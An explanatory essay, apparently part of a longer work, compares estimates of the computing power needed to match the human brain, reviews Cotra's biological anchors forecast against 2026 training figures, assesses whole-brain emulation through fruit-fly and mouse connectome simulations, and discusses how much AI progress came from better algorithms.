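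If human intelligence required several very unlikely steps, they would tend to be spread across the roughly four billion years of life on Earth. If five such steps fell at random over that time, there is less than a 1% chance that a particular one came within six million years of the step before it. Yudkowsky concludes that any such steps probably came much earlier, perhaps at the origin of life or of many-celled organisms, and that the path from ape to human was about as easy as it looks. He adds that a step that was nearly impossible for evolution might be simple for an engineer.

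That accounts for the luck of the planet, but not for the choice of which animals to study. Elephants, whales, gorillas and parrots all evolved large or densely packed brains, but none of them developed science. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, yet they died out. Studying only human ancestors overstates the returns on intelligence because it selects the lineage in which intelligence was most successful.

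For AI, this matters less than it would for a single species, because developers can try many designs, keep the one that works and run as many copies of it as their chips allow. One success among many lineages shows that a large jump is possible, but it gives little reason to expect that the next tripling of hardware, or the next improvement in design, will produce one.

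## Estimates of the computing power a human-level mind needs

Forecasters compare a brain with a computer by converting what the brain does into operations per second. This began as an argument about whether AI lacked computing power or theory. In the early 1970s John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that existing computers were already fast enough for human-level intelligence and that only theory was missing, which he joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. His student Hans Moravec was trying to make one of those computers judge distances from pairs of pictures. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that the machine was hopelessly slow even at that, so matching a whole nervous system was even further out of reach.

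### From synapses to operations per second

The usual method multiplies the number of synapses in the brain (the junctions where one neuron signals to another) by the number of signals each synapse receives per second and the number of arithmetic operations a computer needs to reproduce the effect of one signal. Suppose the brain has 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, each receives one signal a second, and each signal takes 10 operations. The brain then does the equivalent of 10<sup>14</sup> × 1 × 10 = 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second.

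Nobody knows any of the three numbers well. Carlsmith (2020) gives a range for each in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He consulted more than 30 experts for the report, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know when to expect advanced AI. The first row below is the example above, the next four each change one assumption, and the last two combine Carlsmith's lowest and highest figures.

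| Synapses | Signals per synapse per second | Operations per signal | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>14</sup> | 1 | 10 | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 1 | 10 | 10<sup>16</sup> |
| 10<sup>14</sup> | 0.1 | 10 | 10<sup>14</sup> |
| 10<sup>14</sup> | 100 | 10 | 10<sup>17</sup> |
| 10<sup>14</sup> | 1 | 100 | 10<sup>16</sup> |
| 10<sup>14</sup> | 0.1 | 1 | 10<sup>13</sup> |
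| 10<sup>15</sup> | 1 | 100 | 10<sup>17</sup> |

Older estimates often assumed that each neuron sends around 100 signals a second, because some neurons can fire that fast. Carlsmith thinks this is much too high for an average. He cites a calculation that an average of 1.8 signals a second would use more energy than the brain normally does, and that 13 would use more than the whole body does.

If a signal only raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, a computer can imitate it with one operation, an addition. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 operations per signal allows for subtler effects, such as channels in the cell membrane that take time to open and close.

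A computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. A simple model of a neuron takes about 10<sup>4</sup> operations a second, so 10<sup>11</sup> neurons add another 10<sup>15</sup>. But some of the neural networks that researchers have trained to imitate single cells closely use as many as 10<sup>10</sup> operations a second per cell, which would come to 10<sup>21</sup> for a whole brain. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10<sup>21</sup>. (Simulating the brain's chemistry in detail would take far more, but a machine could presumably do the same tasks without that.)

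The uncertainty is hard to reduce because nobody has a working model of even a simple brain to check estimates against. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used the same method with 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup>, which he rounded to 10<sup>17</sup> and treated as close to the most a brain could need. With one signal a second, the product would be 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup>, so the assumed firing rate accounts for nearly all of the difference between Bostrom's figure and Carlsmith's best guess.

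Moravec based his estimate on the retina rather than on a count of synapses. The retina is the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and he chose it because robot vision programs already did something similar. It detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10<sup>9</sup> instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second for the whole brain.

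That last step depends on measuring size by volume. The brain has only about a thousand times as many neurons as the retina, which has about 100 million, so scaling by neuron count would give 10<sup>12</sup>. Moravec checked his figure against chess. Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov, using chips that did the work of a computer with a thirtieth of the power he estimated for a brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, but he had no independent evidence for that fraction, and a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

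Moravec estimates 10<sup>14</sup>, Bostrom at most about 10<sup>17</sup>, and Carlsmith 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>. These estimates agree better than one might expect, though Bostrom's and Carlsmith's would both be wrong if signals at synapses are the wrong thing to count.

All of them are also estimates of how much computing power would be enough. Carlsmith compares the problem to checking whether you have enough bricks for a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. That many would do, but a better design might need far fewer. A brain-based estimate can therefore give some reassurance that we have enough hardware, but it can't show that a better-designed mind would need as much as a brain.

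### Running a mind and creating one

In 2020 a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 could do 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, and Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about a billion dollars, could do 4 × 10<sup>17</sup>. If Carlsmith's best guess is right, the world already had the processors to run a human-level mind, though nobody had the software for one. Carlsmith warns that memory and the speed of moving data matter too.

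Creating a human-level mind takes much more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10<sup>10</sup> operations to classify a picture but took 10<sup>19</sup> to train, a billion times as many. For a person, one could count the computation the brain does as the person grows up. Thirty-two years is about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second the total is about 10<sup>24</sup>.

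One could also argue that growing up is only the last stage of training, since evolution had already shaped the newborn's brain. Counting evolution would make the total computation enormously larger.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts that in 2020 Open Philanthropy asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. She asked how much compute it would take, with 2020 methods, to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew, so she took six possible answers from biology, which Epoch AI calls hypotheses or "bioanchors", and gave each a weight.

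| Anchor | Median training compute with 2020 methods (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10<sup>31</sup> | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10<sup>38</sup> | 15% |
| Evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

The remaining 10% was for the possibility that all six were too low.

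The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does from birth to age 32. Cotra's median is much higher than the 10<sup>24</sup> calculated above, partly because she expected the first artificial learners to be less efficient than an evolved one.

For the neural network anchors, Cotra imagined a network that does about as much computation per second as a brain and used scaling laws to estimate how many examples it would need. The computation needed for training then depends on the "horizon", which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. Suppose the network uses 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second of experience and needs 10<sup>14</sup> examples. If judging each example takes one second of experience, training takes 10<sup>29</sup> operations. If it takes a million seconds (about 12 days), as it might for running a small research project,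 training takes 10<sup>35</sup> operations.

In the genome anchor, the human genome is what training has to find. The network has about as many parameters as the genome has bytes, under a billion, but each trial is very long because the only feedback in evolution came from whole lives.

The evolution anchor is the total computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. If 10<sup>21</sup> tiny animals were alive at any one time and each did 10<sup>4</sup> operations a second, the total over 600 million years (2 × 10<sup>16</sup> seconds) would be 2 × 10<sup>41</sup> operations.

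To turn these totals into dates, Cotra projected how much computing a dollar would buy and how much a project would be willing to spend. She also expected better methods to reduce the amount of computing required. For the lifetime anchor, she assumed that the requirement would halve every three and a half years, up to a limit of about a hundredfold, taking it from 10<sup>28</sup> in 2020 to 10<sup>26</sup> by 2100. For the short-horizon and genome anchors, it halved every three years. She took the probability of transformative AI by a given year to be the chance that somebody could afford the required computing by then. Her forecast centred on the 2050s.

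### Whether the comparison fixes a date

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but being able to supply a computer with 20 watts doesn't mean AI is near, because computers use energy so differently from brains. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that they also use computation very differently, so matching the brain's operations is no better a guide to when AI will arrive than matching its watts. The compute needed to train AI depends on the method. One method might need 10<sup>34</sup> operations and a later one 10<sup>26</sup>, and we can't learn from the brain which of them researchers will have by 2030.

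Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, defended the anchors as a way to bound a forecast rather than pin it down exactly. Suppose 10<sup>24</sup> operations is about the least that could work and 10<sup>41</sup> is more than enough, a range of 17 factors of ten. If the largest affordable training run grows tenfold every two years, it crosses that range in 34 years. Even very wide bounds on the computing needed can therefore give fairly narrow bounds on the date, as long as the growth continues.

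Neither bound is firm. A machine may not have to learn as a child does, and a good enough method could need less than 10<sup>24</sup>. The evolution anchor leaves out the animals' environment. Rerunning evolution would also require simulating food, predators and weather, which might take far more computation than simulating the nervous systems.

Karnofsky's reply shows that the anchors are still useful, since they give some reason to doubt that human-level AI must be centuries away, as many people still believed in 2020. But he also concedes most of Yudkowsky's point, because Cotra's central date depended on how she weighted the anchors and on her guess about how fast methods would improve, and nobody can measure either in a brain.

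### Cannell's efficient brain

Yudkowsky also expects a well-designed mind to need much less computing power than a brain does. He has argued that the brain uses around a million times more energy than physics requires. Carlsmith cites a 1998 estimate by Laughlin and colleagues that synapses and cells use between 10<sup>5</sup> and 10<sup>8</sup> times the theoretical minimum energy.

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on graphics programming and deep learning, disputed this in a series of essays in 2022 and 2023. He argues that the theoretical minimum leaves out the energy needed to make each operation reliable and to carry signals across the brain. Once that energy is counted, he thinks the brain is close to a Pareto frontier, where a designer could improve its energy use, speed or size only by making something else worse. He also regards human brains as standard primate brains,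 somewhat scaled up and trained for longer. If evolution has already found a very efficient design, a seed AI that rewrites itself will find few large savings and will soon have to wait for better hardware. Cannell concludes that an extremely fast takeoff is possible but unlikely.

Even if Cannell is right about energy, a brain could do nearly as many operations per watt as physics allows and still use them badly. A chimpanzee's neurons are probably about as economical as ours, so the same argument would have implied six million years ago that apes had little left to gain. Cannell can answer that the human gain came from language and shared culture, and that such a change happens only once. But then his argument depends much more on culture than on physics.

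An AI also has different limits from an animal. An AI that used a thousand times as much power as a brain would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs about $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Chips can take billions of steps a second, while neurons fire a few hundred times a second at most, so a computer can use long step-by-step procedures that a brain would be too slow to carry out.

Finally, today's AIs still learn far less from each example than people do. So even if the brain is the best possible design, AI methods can improve a lot before they match it. Cannell's argument may show a limit to how far a seed AI could surpass us on a given amount of hardware, but it gives little reason to think that a lack of hardware, rather than of good design, keeps people from building one.

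### The forecasts against the record

Bostrom's 1998 hardware forecasts were fairly accurate. He expected the best supercomputers to reach 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second between 2004 and 2008, and 10<sup>17</sup> between about 2015 and 2024. Supercomputers passed the first level around 2005, and Fugaku was well past the second by 2020. Bostrom also argued that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the century, a forecast that runs until 2033.

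The estimates for running a mind have held up reasonably well too. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the forecaster Vladimir Nesov guesses that some of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters for each token. A network does roughly two operations per parameter per token, so at 50 tokens a second one copy would need about 4.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second. That is about half of Moravec's figure and near the bottom of Carlsmith's range. These models couldn't do everything a person can, so the comparison doesn't really test the estimates, but it suggests that much intellectual work needs less computing power than the higher ones.

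The forecasts went wrong on training. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in 2020, and outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year had used less than 10<sup>26</sup>, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). These included some that had advanced the frontier. The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, as backslashN notes. Nesov thinks the larger Fable and Mythos models were probably exceptions, with perhaps 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> for Fable 5.0.

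At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a brain would take about 3,000 years to do the 10<sup>26</sup> operations of a training run, roughly a hundred times the 32 years of the lifetime anchor. If the brain's true figure is 10<sup>17</sup>, the run would take it about 32 years, and if it is 10<sup>13</sup>, ten thousand times that. So we can't say with any confidence whether the models need more computation than people do, although they clearly need far more examples.

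A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is a hundredth of Cotra's lifetime anchor with 2020 methods, and a hundred-thousandth of her short-horizon anchor. She expected the lifetime anchor to fall to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by 2100. Whether or not the 2026 models are transformative, they do much more, with much less training compute, than her central estimates suggested.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, credits Cotra with getting the scaling hypothesis right and predicting the AI boom, but finds her date in the 2050s no longer plausible. Her projections of computing per dollar and of companies' willingness to spend were close. Her big mistake was to estimate algorithmic progress at about 30% a year when it was nearer 200%. Over six years, methods become about five times as efficient at 30% a year and 729 times as efficient at 200%. A model that would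 have taken 10<sup>31</sup> operations with 2020 methods would therefore take about 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> in 2026 at the slower rate, and about 10<sup>28</sup> at the faster one.

Cotra had relied mainly on a study of how much less compute it took each year to match AlexNet at recognising images. Researchers had already made most of the simple improvements on that old and fairly easy task, and methods improved much faster on harder ones. This supports Yudkowsky's objection, because the largest error came from a part of the forecast unrelated to biology. IT之家 reports that McCandlish also attributes many of the recent gains to better algorithms.

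Still, 10<sup>26</sup> operations covers only training a model once somebody knows how. If a chip does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the training run costs about $140 million. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Much of that money goes to serving customers, but some pays for the experiments that produce efficient methods. Cotra's anchors leave those experiments out, so a cheap final run doesn't show that a company with much less computing power could have found the method.

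## Copying a brain or designing a mind

One way to get a human-level mind without searching for a training method would be to copy a mind that already works. Whole-brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular brain's function from a detailed scan of its structure. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compares it to moving a program to a new type of computer. A programmer who knows the language the program is written in can do that without knowing how the program works. Similarly, someone who knew which brain cells connect to which, and how each kind of cell responds to its inputs, could rebuild a brain in software without knowing how it thinks.

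If copying a brain works, people could build human-level AI without understanding intelligence or finding a good design for a mind. They could do it as soon as their microscopes and computers were good enough.

### From a dead brain to a running program

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives the most detailed plan for copying a brain. First, a laboratory preserves a brain, cuts it into thin slices and photographs them with electron microscopes. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, so the images must show details of about 5 nanometres. Next, software lines up the images, traces every neuron through them, finds the synapses, and estimates each cell's type and each connection's strength. Finally, a computer simulates the brain by updating the state of every cell many times a second. It also simulates a body and its surroundings, which provide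 sensory input and respond to movements.

How much computing power it takes to run a human brain on a computer depends on how much detail the program has to include. For each level of detail, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated an early and a late date for when $1 million would buy enough processing power to do it in real time. The early dates assume that supercomputers keep getting ten times cheaper every 3.7 years, and the late dates use the slower trend for ordinary computers.

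| What the program keeps track of | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) | Early date | Late date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10<sup>15</sup> | 50 | 2008 | 2023 |
| Signals of individual neurons | 10<sup>18</sup> | 8,000 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Voltages and currents inside each neuron | 10<sup>22</sup> | 10,000 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Concentrations of chemicals as well | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>6</sup> | 2044 | 2087 |
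| Individual molecules | 10<sup>43</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 2111 | 2201 |

To simulate the voltages and currents, for example, they divide the brain's neurons into 10<sup>15</sup> small compartments. Each compartment needs 10<sup>3</sup> operations per update and 10<sup>4</sup> updates a second, for a total of 10<sup>22</sup> operations a second across the whole brain.

Hardware has since improved at a rate between the two trends. In 2020, 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second cost $10,000, so $1 million bought 10<sup>16</sup>. That is a hundredth of what was needed to meet the early date for modelling individual neurons, but ten times what the slower trend projected for 2023.

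Further down the table, the program needs more computing power but less understanding. Nobody has a complete theory of what a group of neurons does, whereas molecules obey well-known physics. So computing power can replace understanding, but only in very large amounts. Someone who doesn't know whether the currents inside neurons matter has to include them to be safe. That takes 10,000 times as much computation, which on these trends means waiting another 14 to 26 years.

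### Knowing which details matter

Copying a brain in software works only if there is some level of detail below which the details don't affect the brain's behavior. Computers have such a level, so a program can imitate an old games console without simulating the electrons in its circuits. The console's logic doesn't depend on exactly what each electron does. Turbulent water has no such level, because small eddies keep changing the large ones. If brains are like turbulent water, a program that leaves out the small details will not behave like the original.

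Most of the workshop's participants guessed that an emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between the signals of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals. Even within that range, the computing required varies by a factor of ten million. Two participants thought less detail might be enough, and two thought an early emulation might have to include the states of protein complexes.

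The scan must also reveal how cells behave, and an electron microscope shows their shapes much better than their chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that researchers need some understanding of function to decide which data to collect and to tell whether the emulation is right. They add that money can easily buy more microscopes or computers but is less effective at closing gaps in neuroscience.

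So emulation still requires insight, but people need to understand how a synapse works rather than how a person reasons. That looks like a much easier problem, and the fruit fly is the best test so far of whether it is.

### What a simulated fly can do

Researchers have mapped the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing, and correcting it took 33 person-years. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation that Philip Shiu, one of its authors, built on this map with colleagues in 2024. Every simulated neuron follows the same simple rule. It adds its inputs to a total that fades over time, and fires when the total passes a threshold. Shiu's team adjusted only one number, the strength of a synapse, until simulated sugar on the fly's taste cells made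 a feeding neuron fire at about the right rate. They then compared 164 of the model's predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming, with experiments on real flies, and 91% were correct.

That is a remarkable result for a model with a single adjustable number. But feeding and grooming rely on circuits that biologists had already studied closely. The model also had no body, and its neurons were silent until stimulated. It lacked gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells) and nearly all the effects of neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole circuits respond).

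*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) used a map that also includes the fly's nerve cord, its equivalent of a spinal cord. The team kept Shiu's settings, connected the 172,433 simulated cells to a simulated body, and let the simulated fly walk through arenas with smell sources hidden behind walls. It reached 95% of the sources. When the team shuffled the wiring but kept each cell's number of connections, the fly reached only 18%, so the real wiring clearly contains something useful.

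The simulated brain controls less of the fly's behavior than those figures suggest. A hand-written rule compares the smell on the left and right and sets which way the fly turns. The brain supplies only a number for how attractive the smell is. When Minnick and colleagues removed the mushroom body, a part of the brain that handles smell and learning, the fly reached none of the three sources in a test arena. When they then fixed the number at a constant value, the fly reached all three again, so for this task one constant could replace about 4,600 neurons. The walking pattern also came from the body model rather than the brain.

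The simulation's failures help show which details matter. A real fly has an escape neuron that makes it jump, but the simulated one couldn't activate the jumping muscle's neuron because the link between them is partly electrical and the map records only chemical synapses. Adding the electrical link by hand fixed the problem.

The simulation's errors with smell were more serious. In a real fly, 5 to 10% of the mushroom body's main cells respond to a given smell. In the simulation 68% did, and they kept firing after the smell had gone. This also impaired learning. The team could teach the simulated fly to avoid a smell by pairing it with a punishment signal, but the fly learned to avoid the smell almost as well from the signal alone. Both problems largely went away when the team cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of its original value.

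They knew what to repair because biologists had measured how many cells normally respond. Nobody has comparable measurements for most of the human brain, so an emulation of a person could contain many similar faults that its makers wouldn't know how to find.

Researchers can instead train the simulation until it behaves properly. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), for instance, builds the fly's wiring into a controller for a simulated body. But good behaviour after training is weak evidence about the wiring. Minnick and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers connected a worm's wiring to a fly's body through a trained decoder, and the body walked like a fly.

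### Mice, people and the shortage of data

Computing power doesn't limit research on flies, since *FPGAFly* (2026) fits a network of 166,700 fly neurons onto one reprogrammable chip. For larger animals, scientists have enough computing power for some very large simulations but far too little data.

The largest detailed map of a mouse's brain covers a cubic millimetre of its visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Before cutting up the tissue, the MICrONS consortium recorded about 75,000 neurons in the living mouse, so researchers can compare what many of the cells did with how they are connected. The map is not a working model and doesn't reproduce any behaviour. Connections to the rest of the brain end at its edges, and it shows little of the chemistry. The recordings captured six to ten frames a second, too slow to show the exact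 timing of signals. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, people had checked only about 1,700 of the neurons' output fibres by January 2025.

Wang and colleagues built one of the more successful models of mouse vision without using a wiring diagram. They trained an artificial neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from mice watching films, and it learned to predict how the neurons would respond to new films. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, this is a simulation, which matches the outward results. An emulation must also reproduce the steps that lead to them.

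A team led by Lu simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on a cluster of graphics chips. A Japanese group simulated 68 billion neurons of a cerebellum, at 1/578 of real speed. Neither program thinks like a person. Nobody knows how a human brain's neurons are connected, so both teams had to estimate the connections from much coarser data. Both programs also use very simple neurons, so a faithful emulation might still need far more computing power. But they do show that a computer able to simulate a brain's worth of neurons is of little use without a map of their connections.

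Hardware could still become a problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse's brain takes about 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, which one leading chip can manage. But they estimate that it also takes one to two terabytes of memory, several times what such a chip holds. The simulation would therefore have to be split across many chips, and moving data between them is likely to be harder than doing the arithmetic.

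In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power and money for scanning to be most likely to hold back large emulations. They were right about scanning. The website of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* now lists data as the bottleneck, "not hardware or algorithms". No one has yet recorded every neuron in any animal's brain at once, and current methods can't do it in a mouse because light doesn't reach deep enough into its brain. For mammals, researchers will therefore have to work out what cells do from their structure, which they can't yet do reliably.

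Mapping a brain is also expensive. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate that a complete map of a mouse's brain would need $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the software's tracing. The lower total is about $100 per neuron, and at that price a human brain would cost over $8 trillion. Better tracing software should greatly reduce the cost, because most of it is for human labour.

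The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human brain emulation as "likely a few decades away". Earlier projects were too optimistic. The European Union's Human Brain Project received roughly €1 billion over a decade from 2013, but several of the goals it took over from an earlier project proved harder than expected, according to the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 site.

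### Whether a copied mind could improve itself

Suppose a company runs an emulation of a good neuroscientist. She isn't a seed AI at first, because she understands her own mind no better than she did before the scan.

She immediately gains capacity. Hanson points out that copies don't need to grow up or go to university, so their number can increase as fast as people can pay for the hardware, and they might run many times faster than a human brain. A thousand copies at a hundred times human speed would do 100,000 years of work in a year. But they would all be as clever as the original. Hanson adds that a mind might stop learning, or go mad, after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience. At a hundred times human speed, 500 years of experience takes five calendar years. The company could start again from an earlier backup, but it would lose whatever the copy had learned since.

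The copies could also make one large improvement without understanding intelligence. The first emulation will probably include too much detail, since nobody will know what is safe to leave out. The copies could remove one kind of detail at a time and check whether an emulation still talked and reasoned as before. If they found that simulating the signals between neurons was enough, without the currents inside them, each copy would need 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second instead of 10<sup>22</sup>. The same machines could then run 10,000 times as many copies. In Bostrom's equation, recalcitrance would be low until the unnecessary detail was gone, and then it would rise again. The company would by then have a huge number of researchers of ordinary human ability.

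Making any of the copies cleverer is much harder. A scan shows where the connections are but not what they are for, and a change that improves memory might damage judgment. The copies would have big advantages over today's neuroscientists, because they could read every simulated neuron, repeat an experiment from exactly the same starting point, and undo a change that failed. They might learn how brains work quite quickly. But every failed experiment would be done on a person, and Hanson expects most copies with important details wrong to go mad or attempt suicide.

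Nobody fully understands the inner workings of either a brain or a trained language model. But the company that made a language model has the program that trained it, and can change that program to train a better one. A brain emulation has no such program, because the brain it copies was shaped by evolution and then by childhood. To produce a cleverer successor, emulated researchers would have to simulate a brain's growth with some change, and then wait for the new brain to grow up.

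The two routes are difficult at different stages. Designing an AI requires an invention that nobody can plan for a particular date, but whoever makes it can keep adjusting the method. Copying a brain mostly requires a long programme of measurement, after which emulations quickly become faster and more numerous, though the quality of their thinking may improve slowly. Emulated researchers who wanted to create a greater intelligence might do better to design an ordinary AI than to modify their own brains. Emulation could then lead to a seed AI even if no emulation ever became one, though somebody would still have to discover the design.

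### Why trained networks came first

In 1994 Hanson argued that brain emulations might well arrive before human-level AI. Designing a mind from scratch could be one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt, and computers as powerful as a brain would probably exist long before anyone managed it. Meanwhile, people might learn enough about small parts of the brain to copy the whole. He called this scenario "rather likely".

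It hasn't turned out that way. By 2026 AI models were writing most of the code at a leading AI company, while no simulation of any animal, even a worm, met the standard that Zanichelli and colleagues set for a minimal emulation. That standard is strict, with requirements including an accurate wiring diagram, changing connections and interacting neuromodulators, but the simulated flies that can't tell when a smell has stopped would fail a much looser one.

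Hanson considered two options, copying a brain and programming a mind by hand, but not training a network until it works. He was right that people could obtain capable software without understanding it, though they did so through training rather than by copying a brain.

Training has done much of what emulation promised, by replacing understanding with computing power and data. It also involves a kind of copying, because language models learn from what people have written. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a model trained on one person's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. A model trained on the writing of millions of people has the same weakness, but copying what people write is evidently enough for a lot of useful work.

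The success of training favours the view that computing power is the bottleneck. But researchers still had to invent the training methods, just as anyone copying a brain would have to work out which details of a synapse matter.

There was also good reason to expect emulation research to produce AI before it produced an emulation. Researchers need to understand the rules by which neurons and synapses work before they need a scan of a whole brain. An engineer who learned one of those rules could use it at once in an artificial network, while the scanning might take decades more. Sandberg and Bostrom expected partial results to be useful in AI, and listed AI among the technologies that might overtake emulation.

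The reasoning seems sound, but it doesn't describe what happened very well. The brain originally inspired artificial neural networks, but recent detailed brain maps contributed little to language models. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) describes modern AI architectures as "fundamentally different" from emulations.

The fact that trained AI arrived before brain emulation also does not show that training a mind is easier than copying one, because far more effort went into training. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, while Anthropic alone spent billions of dollars on computing in 2026. Some of this difference was predictable, because a company can sell a partly capable language model and use the income to build a better one, but a partial emulation of a person has few customers. Emulation might have come first if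 the world had spent as much on microscopes as it has on chips, but it would have needed that funding for decades with little to sell.

AI may now make emulation cheaper, because better software can take over work such as correcting the tracing of neurons. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers whether emulated people could arrive in time to provide trustworthy human thinking while others develop superintelligence. If a human emulation is still a few decades away, arriving in time would probably require AI to speed up brain research enormously. Emulation is therefore more likely to result from self-improving AI than to lead to it.

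## How much past progress came from computing power and how much from better methods

Trained language models got ahead of brain emulations with the help of both faster computers and better training methods. Several groups have tried to work out how much each contributed. The best-known estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They concluded that better training methods cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 in that time. Over the same period, the compute used for training grew by a factor of about ten million.

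Multiplying the factor of 10<sup>7</sup> from compute by the factor of 22,000 from methods gives 2.2 × 10<sup>11</sup>. Counted in factors of ten, compute supplied 7 of the 11.3 and methods supplied 4.3, or 38%. Later work gives good reasons to distrust both the 22,000 figure and the idea of dividing up progress this way.

### Inferring efficiency from old models

To separate the effects of compute and better methods, researchers need to know each model's release date, training compute and performance. Suppose a 2018 model reached a certain loss with 10<sup>20</sup> operations, and a 2020 model reached the same loss with 10<sup>19</sup>. Methods then seem to have become ten times more efficient in two years. Such neat pairs are rare, so researchers often fit an equation to all the models at once, using compute and date to predict performance. They attribute any improvement that the extra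 compute can't explain to the passage of time, and so to better methods.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with two similar figures. Amodei guessed in 2025 that efficiency was growing about fourfold a year, which means the compute needed halves every six months. Another estimate, based on the falling prices of open models and adjusted for cheaper hardware, was about threefold a year.

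These figures agree more closely than the evidence behind them justifies. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter collects estimates for pretraining and finds that their error ranges run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. One problem is that the date is a poor proxy for the quality of a method, because some companies have better algorithms and data than others at any given time. If the companies with the most compute also have the best methods, the equation can easily count gains from one as gains from the other. Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this might make estimated growth as much as nine times slower, and the essay, whose author had used such an equation, calls that "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

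The essay still argues that progress has been fast, partly based on comparisons that need no equation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. This implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year. The essay's best guess for all training, including reinforcement learning, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

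If efficiency improved tenfold a year, a model released six years after GPT-2 would be a million times more efficient. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years after GPT-2, is still a Transformer with a number of refinements, and those refinements don't seem large enough to explain such a gain. So where did the efficiency come from?

### Undoing the improvements one at a time

The most direct way to find out is to train models with the old methods. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with a small modern Transformer and replaced one component at a time with an older version, a method called ablation. For example, they changed the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the network's parameters during training) and the way the network represents word order. After each change, they measured how much compute the network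 needed to reach the same loss as before.

Most of the improvements gave less than a twofold gain. The common schedules for slowing learning towards the end of training made hardly any difference.

The improvements also overlapped. If you multiply the gains that the team measured separately, a modern Transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as the best kind of language model before Transformers, but with all the changes in place at once, it was only 7.9 times as efficient. This could happen if some of the improvements fix the same problem, since fixing it twice doesn't help. Anyone who combines the gains claimed in separate papers will therefore probably overestimate the total.

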